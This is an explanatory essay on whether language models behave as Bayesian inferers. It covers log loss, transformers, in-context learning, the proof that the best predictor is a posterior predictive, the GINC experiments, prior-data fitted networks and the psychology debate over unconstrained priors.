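# Bayesian accounts of neural network learning and whether language models understand

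## Language models, Bayes' rule and two opposite conclusions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that determines how much a piece of evidence should change the probabilities of rival hypotheses. Language models often behave as if they applied this rule. As a model processes a prompt (the text it has to continue), its predictions change from word to word much as they would if it were inferring what sort of text this is and revising its guess as it went.

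Some people conclude from this that a system which adjusts its forecasts so well to the evidence must understand the text, while others conclude that it only calculates probabilities, without any understanding. Judging either view requires a rough knowledge of how the models work and what Bayes' rule says.

### Tokens, weights and log loss

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In the podcast episode *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (The a16z Show, 2026), the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra pictures a language model as a gigantic table. Each row stands for one possible prompt, each column for one token, and each cell holds the probability that its token comes next after its prompt. With 50,000 tokens and prompts 8,000 tokens long,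 the number of rows would have more than 37,000 digits. No computer could store that table, so a model has to compute each row on demand from a far smaller set of numbers.

Those numbers are the weights of a neural network. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gives an example from vision in an interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. A unit connected to six pixels, three on the left and three on the right, can detect a small piece of a vertical edge. If its weights are large and positive for the left three and large and negative for the right three, it switches on when the left side is bright and the right side dark, and stays off when the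 two sides are equally bright.

Engineers train a large network by starting with random weights and having a program change them little by little to improve the outputs. Hinton describes a crude way of doing this, which is to raise one weight slightly, run a few hundred examples, keep the change if the answers got better overall, and then go on to the next weight. This would be too slow with hundreds of billions of weights. In practice, backpropagation uses calculus to work out, for all the weights at once, whether to raise or lower each one.

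"Better" needs a measure, and for language models the measure is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the prompt "To be or not to". Suppose the next token is "be". If the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 1 bit, at 0.01 it is about 6.6 bits, and a model that had ruled "be" out entirely would incur an infinite loss. Confident mistakes are therefore very expensive. Over a text of N tokens the average is

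L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability the model gave to token xₜ after the tokens before it. This average also goes by the name cross-entropy.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the weights to lower this average over a very large body of text, often trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. To generate a passage, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks one token using the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probabilities with the passage that comes out. The same model can produce bland or wild text depending on how the program picks tokens. Claims that a model follows Bayes' rule are usually about the probabilities.

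### The transformer

Most current language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is initially the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information to each token's position from the tokens before it, in proportions that the network computes afresh for every prompt. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". In the layer's second step, a small ordinary network processes each position separately.

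A layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel and can specialise. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified one kind, which they named the induction head. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* explains that an induction head searches the earlier text for the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the next "Harry" makes "Potter" more probable.

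Each step adds its result to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream, and after the last layer the network converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers can inspect the residual stream partway through a model's computation. For instance, they can train a simple decoder to recover from it whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the decoder succeeds, that proves only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to alter it and see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is much better evidence that the model uses it.

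In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a small transformer with six layers, six heads per layer, 192 numbers in each token's vector and 2.67 million weights. Networks this small are useful because researchers can give them problems with exactly known answers.

### Training after pretraining

The models that people use have had further training. Developers first train the base model on selected examples of instructions with good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs with a high reward more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between responses; for mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of the answer. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills,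 so the result is not a neutral predictor with a removable filter on top. The finished model still produces probabilities for the next token, but they no longer estimate how a text from the internet would continue. The term "next-token predictor" therefore describes the goal of only the first stage of training. Millière and Buckner add that even a training goal doesn't completely describe what the trained system does, and they call the mistake of treating it as if it did the redescription fallacy.

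### Learning without a change of weights

Both stages of training change the weights. When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed, and yet the model can get better at a task within a single prompt. Take this one:

sea = mer, bread = pain, house =

A capable model will give a high probability to "maison". If the prompt were only "house =", little in it would point to French rather than a definition or a line of computer code. The two examples make the difference. This is called in-context learning, which means that a model improves at a task from examples or other text in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The name comes from the paper by Tom Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3.

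It is debatable whether this counts as learning. Sewon Min, who has studied which features of the examples matter, told The Gradient that if learning means gaining a new intrinsic ability, it requires changing the weights. Min thinks the prompt mainly locates an ability that the model acquired in pretraining. The French example fits that description, since the training data must have included both languages. Either way, the effect is temporary. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the examples have no further influence unless another program has stored them and puts them back into the prompt.

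### Bayes' rule

Locating the right task from a few examples is a problem of inference, and Bayes' rule is the standard solution to such problems. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

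On The a16z Show, Misra gives the example of the word "protein", which suggests biology when followed by "synthesis" and fitness when followed by "shake". In a calculation with invented figures, a document containing "protein" has a 70 percent chance of being about biology and a 30 percent chance of being about fitness. The next word is "shake" 1 percent of the time in biology documents and 20 percent of the time in fitness documents, and in this document it is "shake".

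| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "shake" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| Fitness | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.90 |

The products add up to 0.067, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. One word has raised the odds on fitness from less than even to about 8.6 to 1. These posteriors then serve as the priors for the next piece of evidence. If the document goes on to use a word that is ten times as common in fitness writing as in biology, the odds on fitness rise to about 86 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 percent.

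The subject of the document is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly but it affects the words they do observe. A forecaster who only needs to predict the next word can average the forecasts for the two kinds of document, weighting each by the posterior probability of that kind. This average is called the posterior predictive. When Agarwal and colleagues test transformers against Bayes' rule, their hypotheses are also about a latent variable, the hidden task behind the prompt. They make no claim about probabilities over the network's own weights.

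Nobody writes Bayes' rule into a language model, so any such behaviour would have to emerge from training. Misra's interest in this question began in 2020 with a database of cricket statistics. Misra invented a small query language for the database, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training, and collected about 1,500 questions in English with their translations. For each new question, a program put the few most similar examples at the front of the prompt, and GPT-3 then completed the translation. Misra also tracked the probabilities the model assigned to tokens. At the first question, the model gave high probability to ordinary English words and hardly any to the query language. The query language's probability rose with every further example, and by the final question the correct tokens had a probability of almost 100 percent.

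This is weak evidence of Bayesian inference, although it looks like a posterior concentrating on the right hypothesis. Almost any method that picks up patterns from examples, including simple copying, would also grow more confident with more examples. Distinguishing Bayesian inference from these other methods requires knowing how fast confidence should grow, which nobody can calculate for English text and an unpublished training set. Misra acknowledges that critics could fairly ask for more than a resemblance.

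### Two inferences

If language models do resemble Bayesian learners, one could infer that they understand because they update on evidence. Hinton holds something close to this, though he starts from skill at prediction rather than Bayes' rule. Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, quotes Hinton's argument that a system can become really good at predicting how a text continues only if it understands the text. On this view, training a network to predict well makes it understand. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that Hinton was still defending this position at a conference in Tenerife in October 2026, where he argued that the false statements language models sometimes produce don't prove they lack understanding, since people also confabulate about things they believe they know. The inference depends on the easily overlooked premise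 that nothing could predict or update so well without understanding.

The other inference from the same behaviour is that a language model only does Bayesian statistics, so it does not understand. This assumes that a system cannot understand if a calculation of probabilities accounts for everything it does. Misra, who co-authored some of the most precise evidence that transformers can match Bayes' rule, comes close to this position. On the podcast, Misra calls that match perfect and says of the language model, "it's a reflection, it's not a mind." Misra is responding to claims that the models are conscious or want to survive, so the remark is not quite a denial of understanding. Misra accepts that people do Bayesian updating too, but says they also keep learning throughout their lives and grasp causes, which the models do not. Misra (2026) argues in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows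 Where It Stops* that deep learning captures only the outputs of a process, not the process itself.

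## Why the best next-token predictor is a Bayesian average

There is a mathematical reason to expect pretraining to produce Bayesian behaviour. For data of a certain kind, the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss is the posterior predictive, which is a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't involve neural networks.

### The proof

Suppose someone has a bag of coins with different biases. To produce each training sequence, they draw a coin, flip it many times, write down the results and put it back. The coin's bias is the latent variable, θ, and the chance of drawing a coin with that bias is the prior, p(θ). The predictor receives the results but not the bias. Text is a bit like this because each document has its own subject, author and format, which a reader has to work out from the words.

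Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for such sequences. Call the tokens so far the context, c. Among all the sequences that begin with c, the next token is x with probability p(x | c). If a predictor gives it the probability q(x | c), its average loss in that context is

−Σₓ p(x | c) log q(x | c).

The total loss is the average of these terms over all contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. A predictor that can respond to every context separately minimises the total by minimising each term.

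To find the q that does this, subtract the loss that p itself would incur. The difference is

Σₓ p(x | c) log [p(x | c) / q(x | c)],

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the extra loss from forecasting with q when the true probabilities are p, and it cannot be negative. This follows from the inequality ln z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q/p gives

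Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0,

and reversing the sign gives the result. So the lowest loss goes to the predictor whose forecasts equal the true conditional probabilities. The choice of log loss matters here. Under a score that only counted correct guesses, a predictor could do equally well with badly distorted probabilities, provided it ranked the right token first.

What remains is to write the true probabilities in terms of the hidden coin. By the ordinary rules of probability,

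p(x | c) = Σ_θ p(x | θ, c) p(θ | c), where p(θ | c) = p(c | θ) p(θ) / p(c).

The first equation is the posterior predictive and the second is Bayes' rule. If the biases form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.

### Two coins and a uniform prior

Let the bag hold two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The first two flips are heads. The 0.8 coin produces two heads with probability 0.64 and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.04, so the posterior for the 0.8 coin is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 16/17. The forecast of a third head is

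16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17, or about 0.76.

Counting gives the same number. Of 10,000 training sequences, about 3,400 will begin with two heads, 3,200 from the 0.8 coin and 200 from the other. About 2,600 of the 3,400 will continue with a third head, and 2,600/3,400 is 13/17. A learner that only matched frequencies in the training data would therefore reach the Bayesian forecast without any information about coins.

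A predictor that uses only the likelier coin does worse on average than one that weighs both coins by their probability. After two heads, it forecasts heads with probability 0.8, and its average loss is only about 0.005 bits per flip higher. After one head and one tail, the coins are equally probable and the right forecast is 0.5, so using either coin alone adds an average of 0.32 bits to the loss.

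If a coin drawn from the bag is instead equally likely to have any bias between 0 and 1, the posterior predictive probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After two heads in two flips, this gives 3/4, which is close to the earlier bag's 13/17, but the two forecasts move apart as the evidence grows.

| Flips so far | Forecast of heads, two coins | Forecast of heads, uniform prior |
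|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 60 heads, 50 tails | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Under the two-coin prior, each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. The flips therefore affect the forecast only through the number of heads minus the number of tails, and the forecast can never exceed 0.8. Under the uniform prior, 60 heads and 50 tails suggest a nearly fair coin. Both forecasters follow Bayes' rule, but they disagree because their priors differ.

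Ortega and colleagues use the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 to illustrate how much a prediction depends on the prior. Most people continue it with 5, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 29. The better forecast is still 5, because simple counting is a more common source of such sequences. A network could learn this from how often each kind of source appears in its training data.

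A good prior also limits the extra loss from not knowing the true source. If the true source is θ, the Bayesian average assigns any sequence at least p(θ) times the probability that θ assigns it. Its total loss is therefore at most −log₂ p(θ) bits higher than the loss from predicting with θ itself. With two equally likely coins, this limit is one bit, however long the sequence.

This all happens within a single sequence, so a network that has learned the right forecasts makes them without changing its weights. Ortega and colleagues call such inference amortized, meaning that training does the heavy computation in advance. The network doesn't have to represent a posterior explicitly. For the uniform prior, it only needs to count heads and tails.

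The coin example also shows a limit on prompting. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) considered a predictor trained under the uniform prior. A long enough run of flips can make it forecast like someone who knows the coin's bias is 0.2, but no run can make it forecast like someone who knows the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, because its posterior always has a single peak. Their trained networks had the same limit, even when the prompts used optimised vectors instead of real tokens, and only changing the weights removed it.

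### Xie's account of in-context learning

The same mathematics seems to apply to a prompt with a few worked examples, with a task in place of the coin. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their model of pretraining, each document has a latent concept that governs how the text moves from one piece of information to the next. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation.

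Formally, each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves through unobserved states and emits a token at every step. Each state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the state before it, and the concept fixes these probabilities. The pretraining text as a whole is then a mixture of hidden Markov models, just as the coin data are a mixture of coins.

Xie and colleagues use a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". If the model can infer that the examples share the biography concept, it can go from Curie's name to her nationality in the same way.

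The prompt differs from a pretraining document because it joins separate examples. After "German", a biography goes on to an occupation, and hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every concept, including the right one. Bayes' rule still yields a posterior, but the unlikely transitions between examples could push it towards the wrong concept.

The theorem gives a condition under which they do not. Take any rival concept θ and compare it with the true one, θ*. Each example of k tokens supplies some evidence against the rival, which Xie and colleagues measure with KL divergences between the two concepts' forecasts. The start of each example and the delimiter between examples (a line break, say) can supply misleading evidence, which they bound with two error terms. The true concept is distinguishable if, for every rival,

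Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim,

where the sum runs over the k tokens of an example. When this holds, the probability of the prompt under the rival, divided by its probability under the true concept, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With invented figures, if an example supplies 3 bits of evidence against a rival and its boundaries can mislead by at most 1 bit, the odds against the rival grow at least fourfold per example in the long run. As the number of examples goes to infinity, the rivals drop out of the average and the predictor's top answer becomes the best possible one.

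Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, since they add evidence while the error terms stay the same. If some rivals remain indistinguishable from the true concept, their forecasts must be similar to its own, and Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the remaining excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. The main theorem covers only the top answer, so it doesn't guarantee that the other probabilities are right.

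### The GINC experiments

To test the account, Xie and colleagues built an artificial language called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). It has five concepts and a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150 meaningless strings. They trained networks on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. They trained both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

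Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. These are the results for the 50-string vocabulary, with 64 examples of 10 tokens:

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one at the same loss. This is weak evidence that size matters, because the margins of error overlap and the difference disappears with the largest vocabulary. More strikingly, the LSTM predicted documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but handled prompts far better. That is compatible with the proof, in which each context counts in proportion to its frequency. Contexts like these prompts almost never occur in the documents,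 so a network can predict poorly in them with almost no increase in its training loss.

The most informative experiments changed the training data. When all the documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the documents contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. Evidently, the networks must train on documents from several concepts to learn to infer which concept a document came from. They also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training, as one would expect if the prompt only selects among concepts the network has already learned.

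Some oddities of GPT-3 also appeared in this small setting. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. With certain settings, the networks did worse with a few examples than with none, then improved again as more were added. Misleading evidence at the boundaries between examples could explain both effects, but this is uncertain because Xie and colleagues scored the networks against the correct answer under the true concept, not against the exact posterior predictive. Rising accuracy by itself is weak evidence of Bayesian inference, for the same reason that GPT-3's rising confidence in Misra's cricket queries is.

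They also tested GPT-3 on completing passages. It was 70.7 percent accurate with five long examples and 69.8 percent with five short ones, even though the test passages were short. The difference is in the predicted direction, but at less than one point it is weak support.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab links the theory to a result by Sewon Min and colleagues, who replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that the accuracy of 12 language models barely fell. Replacing the input sentences with unrelated text lowered accuracy more, by up to 16 points. On the Bayesian account, the format and the kind of sentence may already identify the task, so the labels only add to the evidence. The post also describes a case that is harder for the theory to explain, in which GPT-3 learned from examples to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Probably no pretraining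 document had that concept. The post suggests that a concept may combine several latent variables, such as a familiar format and a general operation like swapping labels. That may be true, but if concepts can combine so freely, it is hard to tell which tasks the theory rules out.

### What the theorem leaves open

The basic proof averages over all the sequences that a source could produce, whereas real training uses a finite sample. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) shows that, on a finite training set, the predictor with the lowest loss reproduces the frequencies in that set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 sequences of 20 coin flips. Towards the end of a sequence, the flips so far usually match only one sequence in the set, so the lowest training loss comes from giving that sequence's next flip a probability of 1. A predictor that memorised the set in this way would do very badly on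 new sequences. More data makes memorisation harder, and in the experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap between a transformer and the Bayesian predictor generally shrank as the number of pretraining prompts grew.

The proof also assumes that the predictor can be any function. Agarwal and colleagues stress that their version does not depend on architecture. It identifies the best function but does not show whether a given network can represent it or whether training can find it. For particular problems, mathematicians can determine whether a network can represent the best function. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, constructed weights with which a transformer approximates the posterior predictive for Gaussian processes, a standard method of fitting curves with a measure of uncertainty.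 In their construction, the errors in the forecast's mean and variance shrink exponentially as layers are added. Finding out whether training produces such weights requires experiments, which researchers have run on small networks.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that models will get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. This has to be true on average over the training distribution, because the excess loss is exactly the distance from the ideal. But being close on average gives much less assurance about any particular unusual prompt, as the LSTM and transformer results showed.

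Even the ideal predictor can predict badly when the true source is outside the family it assumes. If the two-coin forecaster is given a fair coin, the surplus of heads over tails will drift, and because each unit changes the odds fourfold, the forecast will be close to 0.2 or 0.8 most of the time. The forecaster will be confident and wrong, and more flips won't help, because its prior gives a fair coin zero probability. Xie and colleagues likewise assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated the pretraining text.

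For natural language nobody knows what that family is, and the same data can have more than one description. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After h reds in n draws, the chance that the next ball is red is (h + 1)/(n + 2), the same as the chance of heads after h heads in n tosses under the uniform prior. The urn and the bag of coins give every sequence the same probability, so they have the same best predictor, but only the bag contains a hidden bias to infer. Low loss on text therefore isn't enough to show that a model infers topics, authors or tasks. The last step of the proof turns any description in terms of hidden sources into a posterior predictive, but it doesn't show which description is right.

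Whether training itself amounts to Bayesian inference about the network's weights is a separate question, which the proof doesn't touch.

### Choosing the prior on purpose

Some engineers avoid most of these problems by creating artificial training data. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are trained this way. The designer writes a program that generates datasets, and this program is the prior. Each training step draws a dataset, hides some of the answers and adjusts a transformer to predict them from the rest. By the same proof, the loss equals the average KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's prediction, plus a constant. To make a forecast from real data, the user gives the network the entire dataset as a prompt and runs it once.

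Müller and colleagues trained a network on an unlimited supply of data from a known family of sources. For Gaussian processes with fixed settings, they could calculate the exact answer, and the network's averages and margins of uncertainty were almost indistinguishable from it. When the settings were unknown, no exact formula existed, but the network came closer to the ideal than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster.

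The method has become a practical tool for tables of data, such as medical or credit records. The first version of TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, could handle about 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version that handles up to a million and was pretrained only on synthetic tables. On the TabArena benchmark, a single run of it outperformed all other models, including ones that their developers had tuned and combined. These results are evidence both that the designers chose a good prior and that the network approximates Bayes' rule. The two can't be told apart from these results, because nobody can compute the exact answer for a prior this complicated and compare it with the network's. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces a newer group of these networks, reports that performance on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles the synthetic ones.

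## Five meanings of calling a network Bayesian

Since the posterior predictive is the best possible forecast, any network that forecasts well will come close to it. Whether that makes the network Bayesian depends on what the word means, and researchers use it for at least five claims. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Coherence: the network's probabilities for the next token all come from a single probability distribution over whole sequences.
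2. Matching: its outputs equal the posterior predictive for a specified family of sources and a specified prior.
3. Encoding: its internal states represent the posterior.
4. Updating: its computation carries out Bayes' rule on those states.
5. Training: the process that set its weights approximates Bayesian inference about the weights, or about the functions they compute.

The order is only rough, because the training claim is about a different process and could be true even when the others are false.

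### The evidence for each claim

Coherence needs no evidence. A language model gives probabilities for the next token after every possible context, and multiplying them along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence:

q(x₁, …, x_N) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁).

An autoregressive model forecasts each token from the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a sequence gives a probability for the whole sequence. Over all sequences of a given length, these products add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the model's forecasts are that distribution's conditional probabilities. This is true of every autoregressive model, including one whose weights are still random.

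A network can be Bayesian in this sense and still forecast badly. Even a forecaster who commits the gambler's fallacy qualifies. Suppose this forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, 0.3 after a head and 0.7 after a tail. The probabilities of the four possible pairs are then 0.15 for two heads, 0.35 for each mixed pair and 0.15 for two tails. If we treat the pairs as hypotheses and these numbers as the prior, a first head rules out two pairs, and Bayes' rule gives two heads a posterior of 0.15/0.50, which is the forecaster's own 0.3.

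Matching is a claim that can be tested and found false. A researcher has to specify the family and the prior, compute the exact forecasts, and compare them with all of the network's probabilities, not only its top answer, over many contexts that were not in its training data. The gambler fails this test for every possible bag of coins, because a head makes the coins that favour heads more probable and so can never lower the forecast of another head. A network that passes could still work in many different ways, because different models can give the same forecasts, as the urn and the bag of coins do.

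To support the encoding claim, researchers have to find a mapping from a network's internal states to posteriors. A mapping alone is too easy to find. In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) point out that probabilistic information is already present at the retina, because one can always apply Bayes' rule to what arrives there. Likewise, the tokens of a prompt contain everything needed to compute the posterior, so a powerful enough decoder could do the inference itself. Haefner and colleagues therefore also require that later computations use the state in ways that fit both the rules of probability and the proposed mapping. For a neural network, this means that researchers should use a simple decoder, alter the state it reads, and check that the network's forecast changes as the mapping predicts.

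It is less clear what would count as updating. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), the psychologists Bowers and Davis require a Bayesian algorithm to store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from the incoming data and multiply the two, and to do this for at least some of the rival hypotheses too. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a network could update without multiplying anything. With the two-coin bag, each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four. A network could store the logarithm of the odds, adding 2 bits for every head and subtracting 2 for every tail, which is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by four. Researchers could test for this by changing the stored number partway through the flips and checking whether the next head adds 2 bits to the new value. In a transformer, the sum might instead build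 up from layer to layer, since attention gives each position access to all the earlier flips.

Simple counting, which also gives about 13/17 after two heads, fits the definition even less well. A forecaster can look up the matching sequences among 10,000 stored ones and count how they continued, without using a prior, a likelihood or multiplication. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) describe a similar theory of human memory in their defence of Bayesian psychology, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. In that theory, remembered events act as a sample from the prior, and their similarity to the present situation serves as the likelihood. They conclude that an algorithm can approximate Bayesian inference without having anything intrinsically Bayesian about it.

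In the training claim, the hypotheses are possible weights or functions and the evidence is the whole training set. Researchers can test this claim by training many networks from different random initial weights and checking whether the networks learn each function about as often as its posterior probability implies.

### A lookup table and a thermostat

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and produces the next line. It would sound like an intelligent person, though it only looks things up. Block used it to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues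 that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this.

A Bayesian lookup table could store the exact posterior predictive for each of the roughly 2.1 million possible runs of 0 to 20 coin flips. On those inputs it meets the matching claim perfectly. It almost meets the encoding claim too. With the two-coin bag, a forecast f corresponds to a posterior of (f − 0.2)/0.6 for the 0.8 coin, so a very simple decoder can read the posterior off the entry. But no later step uses the entry, so changing the number stored for two heads doesn't change the number stored for three. The table therefore fails the condition that Haefner and colleagues add, and it doesn't update either.

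Encoding and updating are by definition claims about the inside of a network, so assessing them doesn't require deciding who is right about intelligence. Behaviour does provide some evidence. The table has no answer once there have been 21 flips, whereas a network that counts could carry on. Size is evidence too, since a table for 100 flips would need more than 10³⁰ entries. A language model is far too small to be a table of all its possible prompts, but it could contain partial tables for common ones.

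A thermostat raises the opposite problem, because a Bayesian description fits it even though it produces no probabilities. Suppose it is just a switch that turns the heating on whenever its sensor reads below 20 °C. If the sensor is as likely to read too high as too low, and all temperatures were equally probable beforehand, the room is more likely than not to be below 20 °C exactly when the sensor reads below 20 °C. So the thermostat does what an ideal Bayesian would do.

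Failing to respond to uncertainty would count against describing the thermostat as Bayesian. Suppose rooms of this kind are usually at 17 °C, give or take 2 degrees, and the sensor reads 20.5 °C. If the sensor is accurate to about half a degree, the best estimate is 20.3 °C and the heating should be off. If it is accurate only to about 2 degrees, the best estimate is 18.75 °C and the heating should be on. The thermostat leaves the heating off in both cases, even if its readings have been jumping about. Haefner and colleagues note that people and animals do adjust their decisions as uncertainty changes, roughly as probability theory requires. But someone could still defend the Bayesian description of the thermostat by saying that it has a prior on which its sensor is always accurate.

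### The dispute over free priors

An analyst could also record a network's forecasts and then search for hypotheses and a prior that would make them Bayesian. With no limits on the search, the analyst will always find some, as happened with the gambler, so finding them is no evidence about the network.

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in theories of the human mind. During the 2000s, many proposed that perception, memory and reasoning come close to the Bayesian ideal. Jones and Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), objected that much of this work tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone and set mechanisms aside, as behaviourism had. They also argued that such theories were too loosely constrained. A commentary, *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), sketched a proof that any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if nothing limits the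 priors, likelihoods and utilities (the values a person attaches to outcomes).

Bowers and Davis give an example from motion perception. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this with a prior that favours slow speeds, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor. They admitted that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers then found that at high speeds low contrast can make objects seem faster. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that the model could fit such data too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds. The model therefore doesn't predict whether low contrast will make objects seem slower or faster, because its prior can be changed to fit either result.

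Researchers have similar freedom in choosing utilities. Football goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump early. One team called this optimal for a keeper who would feel worse about conceding a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis object that if keepers did wait, that would also have been optimal, for a keeper who wants to stop goals. With a pretrained language model, this freedom largely disappears because log loss fixes what counts as a good forecast. Researchers can still choose the family of sources and the prior.

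Griffiths and colleagues answer that the charge rests on confusing a framework with a model. Experiments can't refute the Bayesian framework, just as they can't refute the general idea that cognition arises from networks of simple units, but they can refute a specific Bayesian model with a stated prior. They add that rival theories have as many adjustable parts, though less visible ones, and that researchers sometimes measure the prior independently. For a 2006 study of how people predict everyday quantities, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected the real distributions of those quantities and derived the model's predictions from them. This is a good answer for studies that measure the prior, but it does little to defend the model of speed perception, whose prior came from the illusion the model was meant to explain.

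For neural networks, an even better remedy is to choose the prior before training, as the designers of prior-data fitted networks do, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) did this by transferring a Bayesian model's prior into a network. The network could then learn from few examples, as Bayesian models do, and from complex natural data, as neural networks do. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a method that adds a second stage, in which the network can depart from the Bayesian model where human behaviour does.

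Nobody can choose the prior in advance for a model trained on the internet. The next best option is to fit a prior to some of the model's forecasts and test it on others. If a network gives heads a probability of about 0.75 after two heads, both the two-coin prior and the uniform prior fit. After ten heads, the two-coin prior gives 0.80 and the uniform prior gives 0.92, so the network's forecast at that point can test whichever prior the analyst chose. The tests also need to cover more than the favourable cases. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that selective choice of tasks and models weakened the case for Bayesian theories of the mind, and anyone who tests language models faces the same temptation to be selective.

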